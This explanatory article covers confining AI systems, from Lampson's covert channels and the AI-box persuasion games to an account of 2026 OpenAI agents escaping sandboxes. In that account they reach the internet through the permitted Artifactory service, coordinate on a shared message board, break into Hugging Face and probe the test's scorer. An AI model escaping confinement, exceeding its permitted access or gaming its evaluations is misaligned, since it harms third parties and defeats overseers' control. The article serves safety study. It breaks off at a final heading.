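# Confining AI systems when users want live data: can an air gap or sandbox hold?

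## What confining an AI means

Confining an AI, or "boxing" it, means running it where it can affect the outside world only through channels that its operators allow. Researchers have discussed the idea since at least 1993 as a precaution against systems whose goals or abilities nobody can be sure of. The underlying computer-security problem dates from 1973 or earlier.

Suppose a trading firm has an AI that forecasts share prices well. The AI runs on a single machine with no network connection. Each evening an employee loads the day's prices from a drive, and the next morning the traders read the forecasts and decide what to buy. The firm makes money this way, but it would make more if the AI received live prices, and more still if the AI placed its own orders, because a forecast loses value while it waits to be read. The firm therefore has an incentive to connect the AI even if the AI is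 working properly. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, expected owners to face the same incentive, and their first example was financial trading. Their subject was artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that performs at or above the human level across a wide range of tasks.

### The terms

A *box* is any arrangement of this kind. The firm's box is an *air gap*, which means that a computer has no connection to outside networks, so people must carry data across by hand. A *sandbox* uses software or a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one) to limit what a program can read, change and contact on a connected computer. Unlike an air gap, a sandbox depends on its code having no exploitable fault.

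A *channel* is any path by which information or effects pass into or out of a box, such as the drive or the trader who reads the forecasts. A *gate* is a check, by a person or a program, that something must pass before it crosses the boundary. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a shift that the US military was seeking in its robotic weapons, from a human "in the loop", who is a gate because they have to approve each use of force, to a human "on the loop", who is a supervisor because they watch and intervene only if something goes wrong.

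An *oracle AI* only answers questions and takes no other action. The term describes what the AI does, whereas "air gap" describes how it is connected, so a system can be one without the other. An AI on an isolated machine could still control a robot arm attached to that machine, and an oracle could read the whole internet before it answers. The firm's forecaster is both an oracle and air-gapped. But if the traders routinely buy whatever it favours, its forecasts have the same effect as orders, which makes it hard to say that it takes no other action.

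Channels are harder to count than they look. The standard treatment is still that of Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, a three-page paper about a customer who hands private data to a program that somebody else wrote. The customer worries that the program will pass the data to its owner. A program that does its job badly at least leaves wrong answers behind as evidence, Lampson observed, while a leak generally leaves no sign at all. He sorted the possible leaks into three classes:

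- storage channels, such as a temporary file that the program writes and an outsider later reads;
- legitimate channels, such as the bill for the service, in which a program can encode a few bits of the customer's data;
- covert channels, which nobody designed to carry information, such as the program's effect on the speed of the whole computer, which another program can watch and decode.

In the trading firm, the forecasts are a legitimate channel, and the time the machine takes to produce each one is a covert channel if anyone outside can measure it.

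Lampson thought it unlikely that any rigorous method would find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. He wrote that forbidding the confined program to call any other program would be sufficient, but rejected this rule as "quite impractical". His workable version lets the customer dictate what goes into each remaining channel and has the operating system enforce this, which may mean deliberately slowing the program down. A less demanding option, for a customer who can tolerate some leakage, is to cap the rate at which the covert channels can carry data. He also required that a confined program keep no memory from one call to the next, which is a hard condition for a forecaster that is supposed to learn from its earlier mistakes.

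### From no contact to free internet use

Boxes differ in how much communication with the AI they allow. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a ranking, which Yampolskiy had proposed earlier, that runs from none to unrestricted. The trading firm could choose one of several levels in between.

| Arrangement | What goes in | What comes out | What checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contact | Nothing after start-up | Nothing | No check needed |
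| Oracle behind an air gap | Price files, carried by hand | Forecasts on a screen | Staff, who place every order |
| Oracle with a live feed | Prices, over a network link | Forecasts on a screen | Staff, and software that guards the link |
| Sandboxed trader | Live prices | Orders to the exchange | A program that tests each order |
| Sandboxed trader with an allowlist (a list of outside services it may contact) | Live prices, news, data from the listed services | Orders, and requests to those services | A program that tests orders and blocks unlisted addresses |
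| Free internet use | Anything | Anything | Nothing |

The setup in the first row is useless to the firm because nobody can read the forecasts. The air gap ends in the third row, where the first cable goes in, but the AI remains an oracle until the fourth. In the last row, the AI is no longer confined.

Yampolskiy favoured a middle point, where people ask the AI only "safe questions", meaning questions that a human could answer without a superintelligence's help. He reasoned that a researcher choosing between two possible cancer treatments would in principle find the better one anyway, so the AI merely speeds up the work. The definition fits trading poorly because it ignores how long the human would take. An analyst with a week to spend could perhaps work out what a share should have cost at one particular second, but a trading firm would be paying for the AI's speed, which the definition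 treats as harmless.

### What a box protects

Confining an AI can protect the world from the AI, or it can protect the AI and its data from outsiders. The firm's air gap does both, because it keeps the forecaster off the network and keeps rivals from copying the forecaster or reading the firm's positions. Other measures do only one of these. A lock on the server room stops thieves but does not restrict a program already running inside. A program that tests outgoing orders protects the market and the firm's capital but would not stop a rival from stealing the forecaster.

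Lampson's box protected data from the program's owner, whereas in AI boxing the owner does the confining. In later guidelines, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) wanted sandboxing software to guard against information leaks, as Lampson's box did, but also against social engineering (manipulating people into helping) and cyberattacks from within the container.

When someone proposes to relax an AI's confinement, it helps to know which purpose the confinement serves. Suppose the firm's managers approved the air gap because they feared theft, and an engineer then offers them a live price feed over an encrypted line. Encryption protects reasonably well against theft, so they agree without anyone having asked what the AI could do with a connection.

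### Where the idea came from

Lampson developed his vocabulary of channels for ordinary programs. In 1993 the computer scientist Vernor Vinge considered confining superhuman machines and judged it impractical, because a mind that thought far faster than its keepers could eventually devise "helpful advice" that would also set it free. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played a boxed AI in two role-played conversations to test whether a person determined to keep the AI in could be talked into releasing it. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers called the project a "leakproof singularity" and proposed confining the AI to a virtual world, where people could watch it before deciding whether to release it. Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, connected Chalmers's proposal back to computer security by defining an AI confinement problem, and offered a protocol that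 he said might delay harm from a superintelligence while people benefited from it. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined methods of controlling one design, the oracle.

Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey was published online in December 2014 and appeared in the journal's 2015 volume. It added to this line of work by considering the owner's motives as well as the AI's abilities. They pointed out that external constraints make an AGI less useful to its builders, which lowers the chance that everyone will apply the constraints.

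Work after the survey gave confinement a narrower purpose. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), by the same three researchers as the later sandboxing guidelines, treats containment as a way to test an AGI safely before using it. The test itself may be unsafe if the system has reason to tamper with the test environment, copy itself onto the internet or talk its developers into something dangerous. Confinement for testing ends when the system passes, but the trading firm has to keep its forecaster confined for as long as it uses it, even in quarters when a competitor earns more.

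### Escape and voluntary opening

That leaves two ways for a box to fail. In an *escape*, the AI crosses the boundary without permission, for instance by exploiting a fault in the sandbox or by hiding code in a file that an employee carries out. Escapes have already happened. In 2026, several OpenAI agents gained access to the internet in the course of cyberattacks. In a *voluntary opening*, the owners widen or remove the box themselves, for profit or convenience. They could do this gradually, moving down the table above one row at a time, each time for a sensible commercial reason.

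Confinement can fail because the AI breaks out or because its owners loosen the restrictions, and completely solving one problem does nothing about the other. Suppose a firm has a sandbox with a mathematical proof that no program inside can get out. If a manager then adds a live data feed and a line for placing orders, the proof no longer applies, because it covered the sandbox without those connections. A second firm's owners have signed away any right to loosen their sandbox, and they keep their word, but the AI finds a fault in the sandbox and escapes. Better engineering would have prevented the second failure. Preventing the first required a rule the managers could not waive, or a smaller reward for waiving it.

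The two failures affect each other. Every opening adds channels that an AI looking for a way out can try, while owners have less reason to get rid of a box that is cheap and easy to work with. Sotala and Yampolskiy cautiously recommended developing off-the-shelf confinement software, because teams are more likely to take a precaution that is easy to deploy. But they also worried that a team running such software might believe it had done its duty.

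Persuasion is a borderline case. Under the rules Yudkowsky wrote after his two tests, the person playing the AI wins only if the gatekeeper, who has both the power and the right to free the AI, really decides to do so. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release does not count. A release won by persuasion fits the definition of an opening, because someone entitled to give permission gave it. But the AI's own output changed the gatekeeper's mind, so it makes more sense to count the release as a failure to resist the AI. A rough test is whether the owners would have opened the box if the AI had simply kept doing its job.

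For the trading firm, the answer may well be yes. Good forecasts give its owners a reason to connect the AI to a live feed, even if the AI doesn't intend this. Yudkowsky's set-up could not have measured this effect, because it paid the gatekeeper to keep the AI in, whereas the firm's owners forgo money every day they do so. His rules allowed no real-world stakes except a small sum, $10 in the first test and $20 in the second, which the AI's player owed the gatekeeper if the AI stayed in.

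Profit is only one motive for releasing a confined AI. The survey also mentions people close to death, or on the losing side of a war, who might free a dangerous system because a small chance of rescue is better than none. Designers might also think an advanced mind morally deserves more freedom. Those cases are hard to study in advance. Trading is easier to study because firms have been deciding for years how much delay they will accept from checks.

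*High-frequency trading* (HFT) is automated trading whose profit depends on reacting within milliseconds or microseconds. *Latency* is the delay between an event and a system receiving data about it or responding to it. Any gate adds some latency, and having an employee carry data across an air gap on a drive adds hours. Sotala and Yampolskiy noted that HFT programs already act far too fast for a human to approve each trade. They predicted that the financial markets would quickly take up most advances toward general AI, and that oracles were therefore unlikely to stay oracles for long. They argued this from incentives and offered no measurements. The HFT programs they described were also narrow, far from the machines that worried Yudkowsky or Chalmers. We can therefore learn much from HFT about how owners behave when a check costs them money, but little about whether a sandbox would hold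 against a very capable AI.

So whether confinement can last depends on whether the box can hold the AI and whether the box's owner will keep it closed despite having an interest in opening it.

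## Arguments for confinement and their limits

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two ways to make a powerful AI safe: capability control, which limits what the AI can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it wants. He listed boxing under capability control. Researchers who recommend boxing argue that nobody can yet check an AI's motives reliably, and they do not offer it as a substitute for good motives. In the meantime, a box limits the damage and gives researchers more time and somewhere to test the AI. It may also be cheap enough for even a careless project to use.

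### The case for a box

A box's main attraction is that it works the same way whatever the AI's goals. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a shorter companion to Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Thinking inside the box*, gives the example of an AI without limbs, which cannot kick down a wall whether it is malicious or merely mistaken. The paper favours "dumb" precautions over clever ones, because an AI might conceivably hack an advanced electronic lock using only a blinking light. Its sample box is a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals, surrounded by explosives that a gatekeeper can set off and enclosed in a concrete bunker. The AI could still persuade its keepers, but the box rules out every escape that needs a factory or a robot arm.

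Boxing also avoids disputes over which values to give an AI. Libertarians, communists and environmentalists would each want different values in an AI built to act freely in the world, but all of them could accept the same specification for a safe oracle, which is that it stays in its box and answers accurately. The paper infers that a safe oracle is far easier to build than a safe free agent. Whether that is true depends on whether the oracle is kept in by walls or by its own goals. Only the second requires a definition of "stay in the box", and the same paper shows how hard that definition is to write. It would have to cover copies of the AI, slightly modified copies, and groups of programs that together behave as the AI would.

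Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, value confinement mainly for testing. They agree with critics that it is no long-term solution, but want to use it as a laboratory for developing AIs with more robust safety properties, such as value learning and corrigibility. Value learning means that the AI learns what people value and furthers it, and corrigibility means that it helps its makers fix its faults, or at least does not resist them. An AI with both properties would not need confinement, but experience with software suggests that developers are unlikely to get them right at the first attempt, so they need a confined setting in which to test flawed versions.

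A box for testing an AI must contain it and also stop it from tampering with the tests. Babcock and colleagues expected an unsafe AGI to have reasons to fake its results, since a system with almost any goal does better if it keeps running and gains resources. An air gap would not protect the test results, the monitoring software or the hardware, where the AI might hide a dormant copy of itself. They therefore wanted security boundaries inside the box, between the AI and its tripwires (monitors that shut it down if it behaves dangerously), so that the AI could not disable the tripwires or learn what they were.

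Even then, passing a test means little if the AI can tell it is being tested. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* discusses "honey-pots", forbidden resources that the keepers leave within reach to see whether the AI takes them. These can expose a fairly simple system during development, but a much cleverer one would recognise the trap.

Sotala and Yampolskiy found a near-consensus that external constraints might hold less advanced AGIs for a while but would be useless against truly superintelligent ones. Chalmers also expected an early period in which people could watch AIs in a virtual world without giving them any control over ours, and could slow the simulation's clock while they worked on other systems. The value of this extra time depends on how people use it. Confinement is worthwhile if researchers learn how to check an AI's motives in the meantime, even if the box would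 have failed a year later. But people may end up worse off if they spend the time building a business around the AI's answers. Sotala and Yampolskiy warned that people might become unable to reset an AGI they had come to rely on, even if it never left its box.

The argument from cost concerns a team that did not expect to build anything dangerous and may have spent little on security. Its AGI might also be limited enough for a simple box to hold it. Babcock and colleagues argued that if the off-the-shelf software Sotala and Yampolskiy recommended does not work with researchers' tools, or takes too long to configure, somebody will break a security-critical part of it to get on with their work.

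A careless team will not install the kind of containment that limits damage best. Babcock and colleagues divide containment into light, medium and heavy, and heavy containment has to stop the AI from sending any message complex enough to manipulate a person. A team in a hurry would presumably choose the light version. It would also be adding the box to an AGI that wasn't designed for confinement, which Sotala and Yampolskiy considered much less reliable than planning for confinement from the start. They also feared that confinement could create a false sense of security, and that danger is greatest for a careless team because it is the least likely to know that its box is weak.

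One remedy is to stack several imperfect barriers. Babcock and colleagues proposed combining dissimilar mechanisms with intrusion detection, so that a fault in one would not compromise the whole system. Every major sandboxing product they looked up had had a critical fault in the previous two years. Turchin (2021) modelled an ideal confinement on the safety engineering of nuclear power plants, with several levels of defence. If three barriers each fail one time in ten, all three fail together one time in a thousand, but only if the failures are independent. They are not independent when an AI is looking for faults, because the skill that gets it through one barrier will probably help with the next. The true failure rate is therefore likely to be higher than one in a thousand, though nobody knows by how much.

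### A sealed box is useless

Chalmers named the ideal of a leakproof singularity and then argued that it was "impossible, or at least pointless". An AI is useful or interesting to people only if it has some effect on them. At a minimum, they have to observe it, which lets information from the AI's world reach and affect them. Any useful box therefore has an outward channel.

He thought that information leaking in was also dangerous. An AI that understood human psychology could work out what to say, or what to do in front of an observer, to make people release it. In his view, the keepers should therefore not talk to the AI or give it human texts, and they should remove any quirks from its virtual world that suggest somebody designed it. Present-day language models already fail this condition because they learn from human text. Sotala and Yampolskiy pointed out that an AGI that did not know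 about humans would be less likely to manipulate them, but people could use it for far fewer tasks.

A newer version of the objection applies even if the AI manipulates no one. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an online essay that Yudkowsky helped to write, describes a hypothetical superintelligent AI that may talk to only one person, Alice, who builds the technology it designs. If the designs are beyond anything humans could invent, Alice will not fully understand what she is doing, and she has in effect become the AI's arms and legs. The essay concludes that people lose the safety of the box as soon as they let the AI affect the world in order to use it.

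Chalmers's argument establishes that no useful box is leakproof, but some leaks are much worse than others. Lampson had already settled for capping the rate of leaks he could not close. Chalmers himself thought a leakproof box worth approximating for early systems, though he expected a superintelligence to get out if it wanted to. Alice's trouble is that she cannot check what she builds. If she asked the AI for the factors of a very large number, she could quickly check the answer by multiplying them together, without trusting the AI. A new drug or machine is much harder to check, because it can do what its designer promised and something else as well. The essay is persuasive about such inventions, which are what many developers most want from a superintelligence, but less persuasive about answers that people can verify.

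### Gatekeepers can be persuaded

Any channel that ends at a person gives the AI a chance to persuade that person. Yudkowsky devised his AI-box games for people who said they could always just refuse to let the AI out. One player acts as the AI and the other as the gatekeeper, and they talk in a private text chat for at least two hours. The gatekeeper has to keep talking but may resist in any other way, including by arguing illogically or flatly refusing. The AI's player may lie and decides the result of any test in the story. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI's player can say the AI has provided one, and both treat it as real. Afterwards, neither may reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree.

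Yudkowsky won both of the games he played in 2002. People then began to offer him thousands of dollars to play against them, and he played three more games, winning the first and losing the other two. He stopped because he did not like the person he became when he started to lose. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* cites his overall score, three wins in five, as evidence that even a human can argue his way out of a box. Another player, Tuxedage, reported a win as the AI in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. To find out whether the win had been luck, Tuxedage then played the two highest bidders and lost both games. One of those games ran for two and a half hours and about 13,000 words, with a fee of $300 for playing and another $750 for a win.

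A single win refutes the claim that no human could ever persuade a gatekeeper, but it is weak evidence of how often persuasion works. Three wins in five games is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, and that range assumes a fair sample of opponents, which Yudkowsky did not have. At first he played only people who recommended boxing and could not imagine losing, and later opponents volunteered by offering money. The man who lost the third game wrote afterwards that he had intended to be indifferent to the stakes and that he still supported boxing.

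The secrecy weakens the evidence further. Yudkowsky kept the transcripts private because he thought people who read a winning argument would say it would not have worked on them. But without transcripts, nobody else can tell whether a gatekeeper gave in to something a real AI could say or to something that only made sense in a game. Nor can they check that the players followed the rules. Yudkowsky wrote the rules down only after the first two games, though he says he had followed his side of them. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which seems right.

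Even a poor persuader may succeed if it gets enough attempts, so the worry does not depend on these games. Suppose that each day's conversation with an AI has a 1% chance of ending in its release, independently of the other days. A laboratory that talks to the AI during a five-day test has about a 5% risk of releasing it. A firm that consults it on 250 working days a year has about a 92% risk in the first year. The 1% is invented, but the comparison shows why a box can be good enough for testing but not for permanent use.

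The best reply is to stop giving one person the power to release the AI. Yudkowsky's rules assume a single gatekeeper with sole authority, but a real laboratory could require several people to agree or build a box that no message from a reader can unlock. Yudkowsky suggested committees of gatekeepers as a variant for others to try. A committee helps less if all its members would profit from the release. Gatekeepers could also still accept the blueprint for a dangerous machine or grant a limited internet connection that a real AI could exploit, neither of which counts as a loss under the rules. A real AI might find it easier to obtain such a favour than to get an open decision to release it.

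### No program can test every program for harm

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues tried to settle the question with a proof, which also appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021. They start from the halting problem. Alan Turing showed that no general procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will finish or run for ever.

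They then imagine a similar procedure for harm, called Harm. Given a program R and its input D, Harm always finishes, and it answers "yes" if running R on D would harm people and "no" if it would not. A perfect gate would consult Harm and run R only when the answer was "no". The proof that Harm cannot exist goes as follows:

1. Assume that Harm exists.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and, if T finishes, carries out an action that harms people.
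3. Running T harms nobody, because T only computes and has no contact with the outside world. So HaltHarm harms people if T finishes, and otherwise it never reaches the harmful action.
4. Ask Harm about HaltHarm. If the answer is "yes", T finishes. If it is "no", T runs for ever.
5. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem for every T and every I. Turing proved that nothing can do this, so Harm does not exist.

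They apply the result to a superintelligence by assuming that it can simulate any other program, that its input is as complex as the state of the world, and that at least one operation it can perform harms people.

The proof is valid, but it rules out only a test that gives the right answer about *every* program. Yampolskiy, who doubts that anyone can contain a powerful AI, notes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the result covers only arbitrary programs. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) likewise notes that the halting problem does not prevent a procedure from answering correctly for some inputs. For example, a program that only prints one word and then exits clearly halts.

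Alfonseca and colleagues described the busy beaver problem, a search for the very small program that writes the most symbols before it stops. At the time, researchers believed that about 40 of the programs with five internal states never stop, but had not proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all the remaining cases using methods that worked for these programs, although there is still no general method for deciding whether a program stops.

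The proof also uses a stricter definition of a gate than safety requires, because the paper's gate must stop harmful programs and let all the others run. A gate that blocks every program it cannot show to be harmless does not have to be right about every program. It will block some harmless ones, which makes the system less useful. At the extreme it blocks everything, and the result is the pointless box that Chalmers described.

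Confining a particular program by restricting its channels does not require Harm. HaltHarm is dangerous only because it has a harmful action available. Suppose that the operators run a program on an isolated machine whose only output is a lamp with three settings, for "yes", "no" and "undetermined", and that they cut the power after an hour. They cannot predict in general what the program will compute, but they know that every run will end within the hour and that the lamp will show one of the three answers or nothing. They only need to ask whether any of those results could hurt someone. That depends on who is watching the lamp and how they will respond, so the operators cannot settle it with a theorem about programs. They also have to be right that the lamp is the only channel, and Lampson's doubts about finding every channel apply here too.

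Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this kind of reply. They accept that engineers can prove useful facts about restricted programs, for example in train scheduling. But they think such restrictions would not help with a superintelligence, because people would want it to work on epidemics, poverty and climate change, which would require powerful sensors and the state of the world as input. This may be true, but it is a claim about what people will want from the AI, and the theorem does not support it. Alfonseca and colleagues also concede that people run billions of programs every day without formal guarantees and are right to feel confident for practical purposes. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified with a superintelligence, but acknowledge that computability theory cannot settle the question.

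### Safe questions and narrow answers

If no useful box is leakproof, operators have to decide how much information to let through. Babcock and colleagues describe Yampolskiy's ranking as based on the amount of information shared, which operators can measure in bits. One bit is enough to choose between two equally available answers, and each further bit doubles the number of possible answers.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined narrow output of this kind as one safeguard. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests limiting an oracle to "yes", "no" or "undetermined", which comes to about 1.6 bits per answer. Smuggling out a message of 500 letters, at five bits a letter, would then take nearly 1,600 answers. If the oracle could give probabilities to three figures, at about ten bits each, it would take 250. Narrow output slows such messages considerably, but it doesn't stop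 an oracle from influencing people through the plain content of its answers.

Yampolskiy's rule about safe questions, which humans could answer without a superintelligence, is meant to limit the content of the AI's answers. A question close to his own example is which of two drugs to try first, when human chemists have made both and a laboratory has the money to test both. The answer is one bit, and people could find the better drug without the AI by running the trials. If the AI lies, the laboratory tests the worse drug first and then moves on to the other. The lie delays the result by one trial, which is serious if patients are dying in the meantime, but it gives the AI no power over the final result.

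Asking the AI which drug to test first is less safe if the circumstances change slightly. If the money runs out after one trial, the first drug tested is also the only one, and the AI has chosen which drug reaches patients. If the AI designed one of the drugs, it has already sent out something far more complicated than a one-bit answer. If the laboratory asks ten thousand similar questions, the AI is setting the direction of the laboratory's research, even though each question was safe on its own. Yampolskiy's definition is based on whether a human could find the answer, but safety also depends on whether a human will.

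| What the laboratory asks | Possible answers | Bits | How people could check the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these two drugs should we try first? | 2 | 1 | Test both |
| How likely is this drug to work, to three figures? | About 1,000 | About 10 | Compare many such estimates with the results |
| In what order should we try these ten drugs? | 3,628,800 | About 22 | Test all ten |
| Why is this drug better? (one page) | Too many to list | Thousands | Read it critically, and risk being persuaded |
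| Can you design a better drug? | Too many to list | Often thousands | Run trials, which may miss a slow or hidden effect |

Another advantage of safe questions is that people can check the answers. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* proposes asking only questions that humans could solve given enough time, then thoroughly checking a random thousand of the answers. The keepers must draw the sample after the AI has answered, so that it cannot behave well only on the questions they will check. If all thousand answers are correct, the keepers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all the answers are wrong. This is good evidence of the AI's average reliability, but the check would probably miss a single well-chosen lie. If the AI lies once in 100,000 answers, a sample of a thousand has a 1% chance of including that lie.

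The paper also suggests putting the same question to several different oracles that cannot communicate, so that a lie succeeds only if they all happen to tell the same one. This works better when there are many possible lies. The question about two drugs has only one wrong answer, so any two oracles that lie will agree. A narrow output slows secret messages but also weakens this check.

Two other safeguards limit what the AI knows. Wiping its memory after each run makes long-term plans harder, though Sotala and Yampolskiy report that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom saw many ways an AI could get round this. Restricting what goes into the box is likely to help less, because people cannot tell how much a clever system will infer from an innocent question. For example, a question about two cancer drugs reveals that the AI's keepers have bodies, fall ill and want help.

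In general, then, a wider channel makes an AI more useful and less safe. But some channels add little usefulness. A live news feed would add almost nothing to the choice between two drugs, so the laboratory can safely do without it. The number of bits in each answer is also an incomplete measure of the danger, because one bit can do great harm if it sets off something serious before anyone can step in. The trading firm's forecaster could also give one-bit answers, predicting only whether a share will rise or fall. If it answers once a day, a trader has all night to consider the answer. If it answers every millisecond during a six-and-a-half-hour trading session, it sends out 23.4 million bits about one share, far too many for anyone to read before the firm acts on them.

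## How sandboxes and air gaps have held in practice

A limit on what may pass through a channel is only as reliable as the mechanism that enforces it. Evidence about such mechanisms grew quickly in 2026, when several companies found that their AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks by running commands and programs) had acted on computers outside their test environments.

### What enforces each boundary

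Sandboxes are older than AI agents. In *Application Sandboxing*, Krzyzanowski (2020) describes two long-standing uses: running software from untrustworthy sources, such as games by unknown developers, and watching what suspicious software tries to do. Sandboxes differ in how they confine the program and in what the operator has to trust.

A *container* packages a program with the files it needs and runs it beside other programs on the same computer. All the containers share the computer's kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and devices. The kernel shows each container only its own part of the machine, so the operator has to trust the kernel, which has millions of lines of code. One exploitable fault in that code can give a program inside a container control of the whole computer, including the other containers.

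A *virtual machine* has its own kernel, running on simulated hardware. A program that takes over this kernel controls only the simulated computer. To reach the real one, it must exploit another flaw, in the software that simulates the hardware. A virtual machine therefore requires trusting less code than a container does, but still a lot. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a tester who found that GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model, broke out often enough to leave no doubt that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot contain such an agent.

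A *network filter* decides which addresses a program may contact, whatever machine the program runs on. The operator has to trust both the filter and every service on the allowlist, because the program may be able to reach other services through a permitted one, which engineers call transitive access. For example, if a trading firm lets its forecaster contact only one data vendor, but the vendor's server will fetch any web page on request, the forecaster can reach the whole web through that server.

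With an air gap, the operator has to trust the people who carry drives in and out, the files on those drives, and everyone who might plug in a cable or a phone for convenience.

*The Sandboxing Manifesto*, a newsletter essay, says people now call almost anything a sandbox, including containers, browser tabs and policy files that sit beside the agent they supposedly contain. It argues that a real sandbox lets people trust a specification of what the agent may do instead of having to trust the agent. People can at least read a specification, but if it permits too much, even software without bugs will enforce the wrong limit.

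### The OpenAI–Hugging Face case

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents got out of their sandboxes during a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks. In each task, an agent had to exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software and bring back a "flag", secret data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from doing such work, to measure their full ability.

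OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August 2026. On the same day, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three investigators had spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact anything not already public, though the investigators say they flagged every redaction that mattered to their conclusions. They did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, so the account of how the confinement failed, and of which staff knew, comes mainly from OpenAI. Hugging Face separately reconstructed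 the break-in from logs.

Each agent ran in its own sandbox with no direct internet access, and OpenAI intended the agents to have no contact with one another. They could use one service outside the sandbox, Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI ran on its own network. Agents needed packages for their work, and Artifactory could download them from the internet. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, calls it the agents' only permitted route to the network. Some other research tasks also had filtered web access. OpenAI wrote that its controls balanced security and utility based on its understanding of the threat at the time.

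| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Wrote a file to Artifactory, the first known case | |
| 12 May | Left a note there asking other agents for a missing file | |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | Around this time, an OpenAI team saw the notes and some forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over Artifactory | Responders traced an alert to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
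| 4–7 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | OpenAI found the compromise, rebuilt the service and resumed the tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | |
| 10 July | Found 14 exposed Hugging Face logins and shared them | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and responded |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced it; OpenAI got in touch as a customer |
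| 19 July | Took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to start shutting the test down |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI connected the two incidents, told Hugging Face and then the public |

In the earliest episodes, which were not hacking tests, agents were looking for data that their tasks required but their sandboxes lacked. On 8 May an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which its sandbox could not reach. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent kept searching for a solution and tried unsuccessfully to reach the internet through Artifactory. The note of 12 May came from an agent that lacked a protein database file. An owner who keeps live data from an AI gets worse results and gives a persistent agent a reason to look for a way around the sandbox.

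ExploitGym created the same situation on a much larger scale. It included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, some of which were probably impossible. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to start probing its sandbox. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for tampering with their surroundings to reach a result, and that such probing became more common during one of the model's training runs.

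### How the permitted service failed

The agents could exchange notes without exploiting a fault because OpenAI had given them a shared login for Artifactory, which let one agent read what another had stored. Lampson described this kind of storage channel in 1973.

To reach the internet, agents had to exploit faults in Artifactory that let them make the service send requests for them. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI withdrew the shared login, blocked the faults it knew about and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board. Less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, agents had reached the internet through it again. By that afternoon, one of them had found a different place in Artifactory to leave messages. As Wijk and colleagues understood it, Artifactory was not designed to isolate its users from one another. If so, it probably had other channels besides the ones OpenAI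 closed.

The virtual machine mattered less than the permitted service, Artifactory. On 9 July two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes. One then tried to connect directly to the internet, but OpenAI's network filter blocked it, so it went through Artifactory, as others had the day before. A stronger virtual machine would have prevented both takeovers, but any agent inside an intact sandbox could still have sent requests to Artifactory.

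OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but only about 1,200 used the main message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. With so many agents trying, one could easily find a way out that any single agent would probably miss, just as repeated conversations raise the risk that a gatekeeper gives in. The others could then learn the method from the message board and use it.

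### The attack and its purpose

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the summary of a detailed timeline that Hugging Face later published. The timeline covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. The agents first took over an application that a customer was running on another company's cloud service, and used it as a base. From there they got into Hugging Face through the system that processes datasets uploaded by users. By OpenAI's count, its agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Hugging Face, the only customer content they opened was five datasets that appeared to concern security tests like ExploitGym.

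Hugging Face inferred that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of them were trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents had found a general way to produce the flags within four hours. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had, and breaking into Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

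Someone designing a sandbox in June 2026 would have had trouble foreseeing this. A designer might guess that an agent would look for an answer key, and make sure none was within reach. It is much harder to list everything an agent might consider useful because of a mistaken belief about its test.

### Warnings and the response

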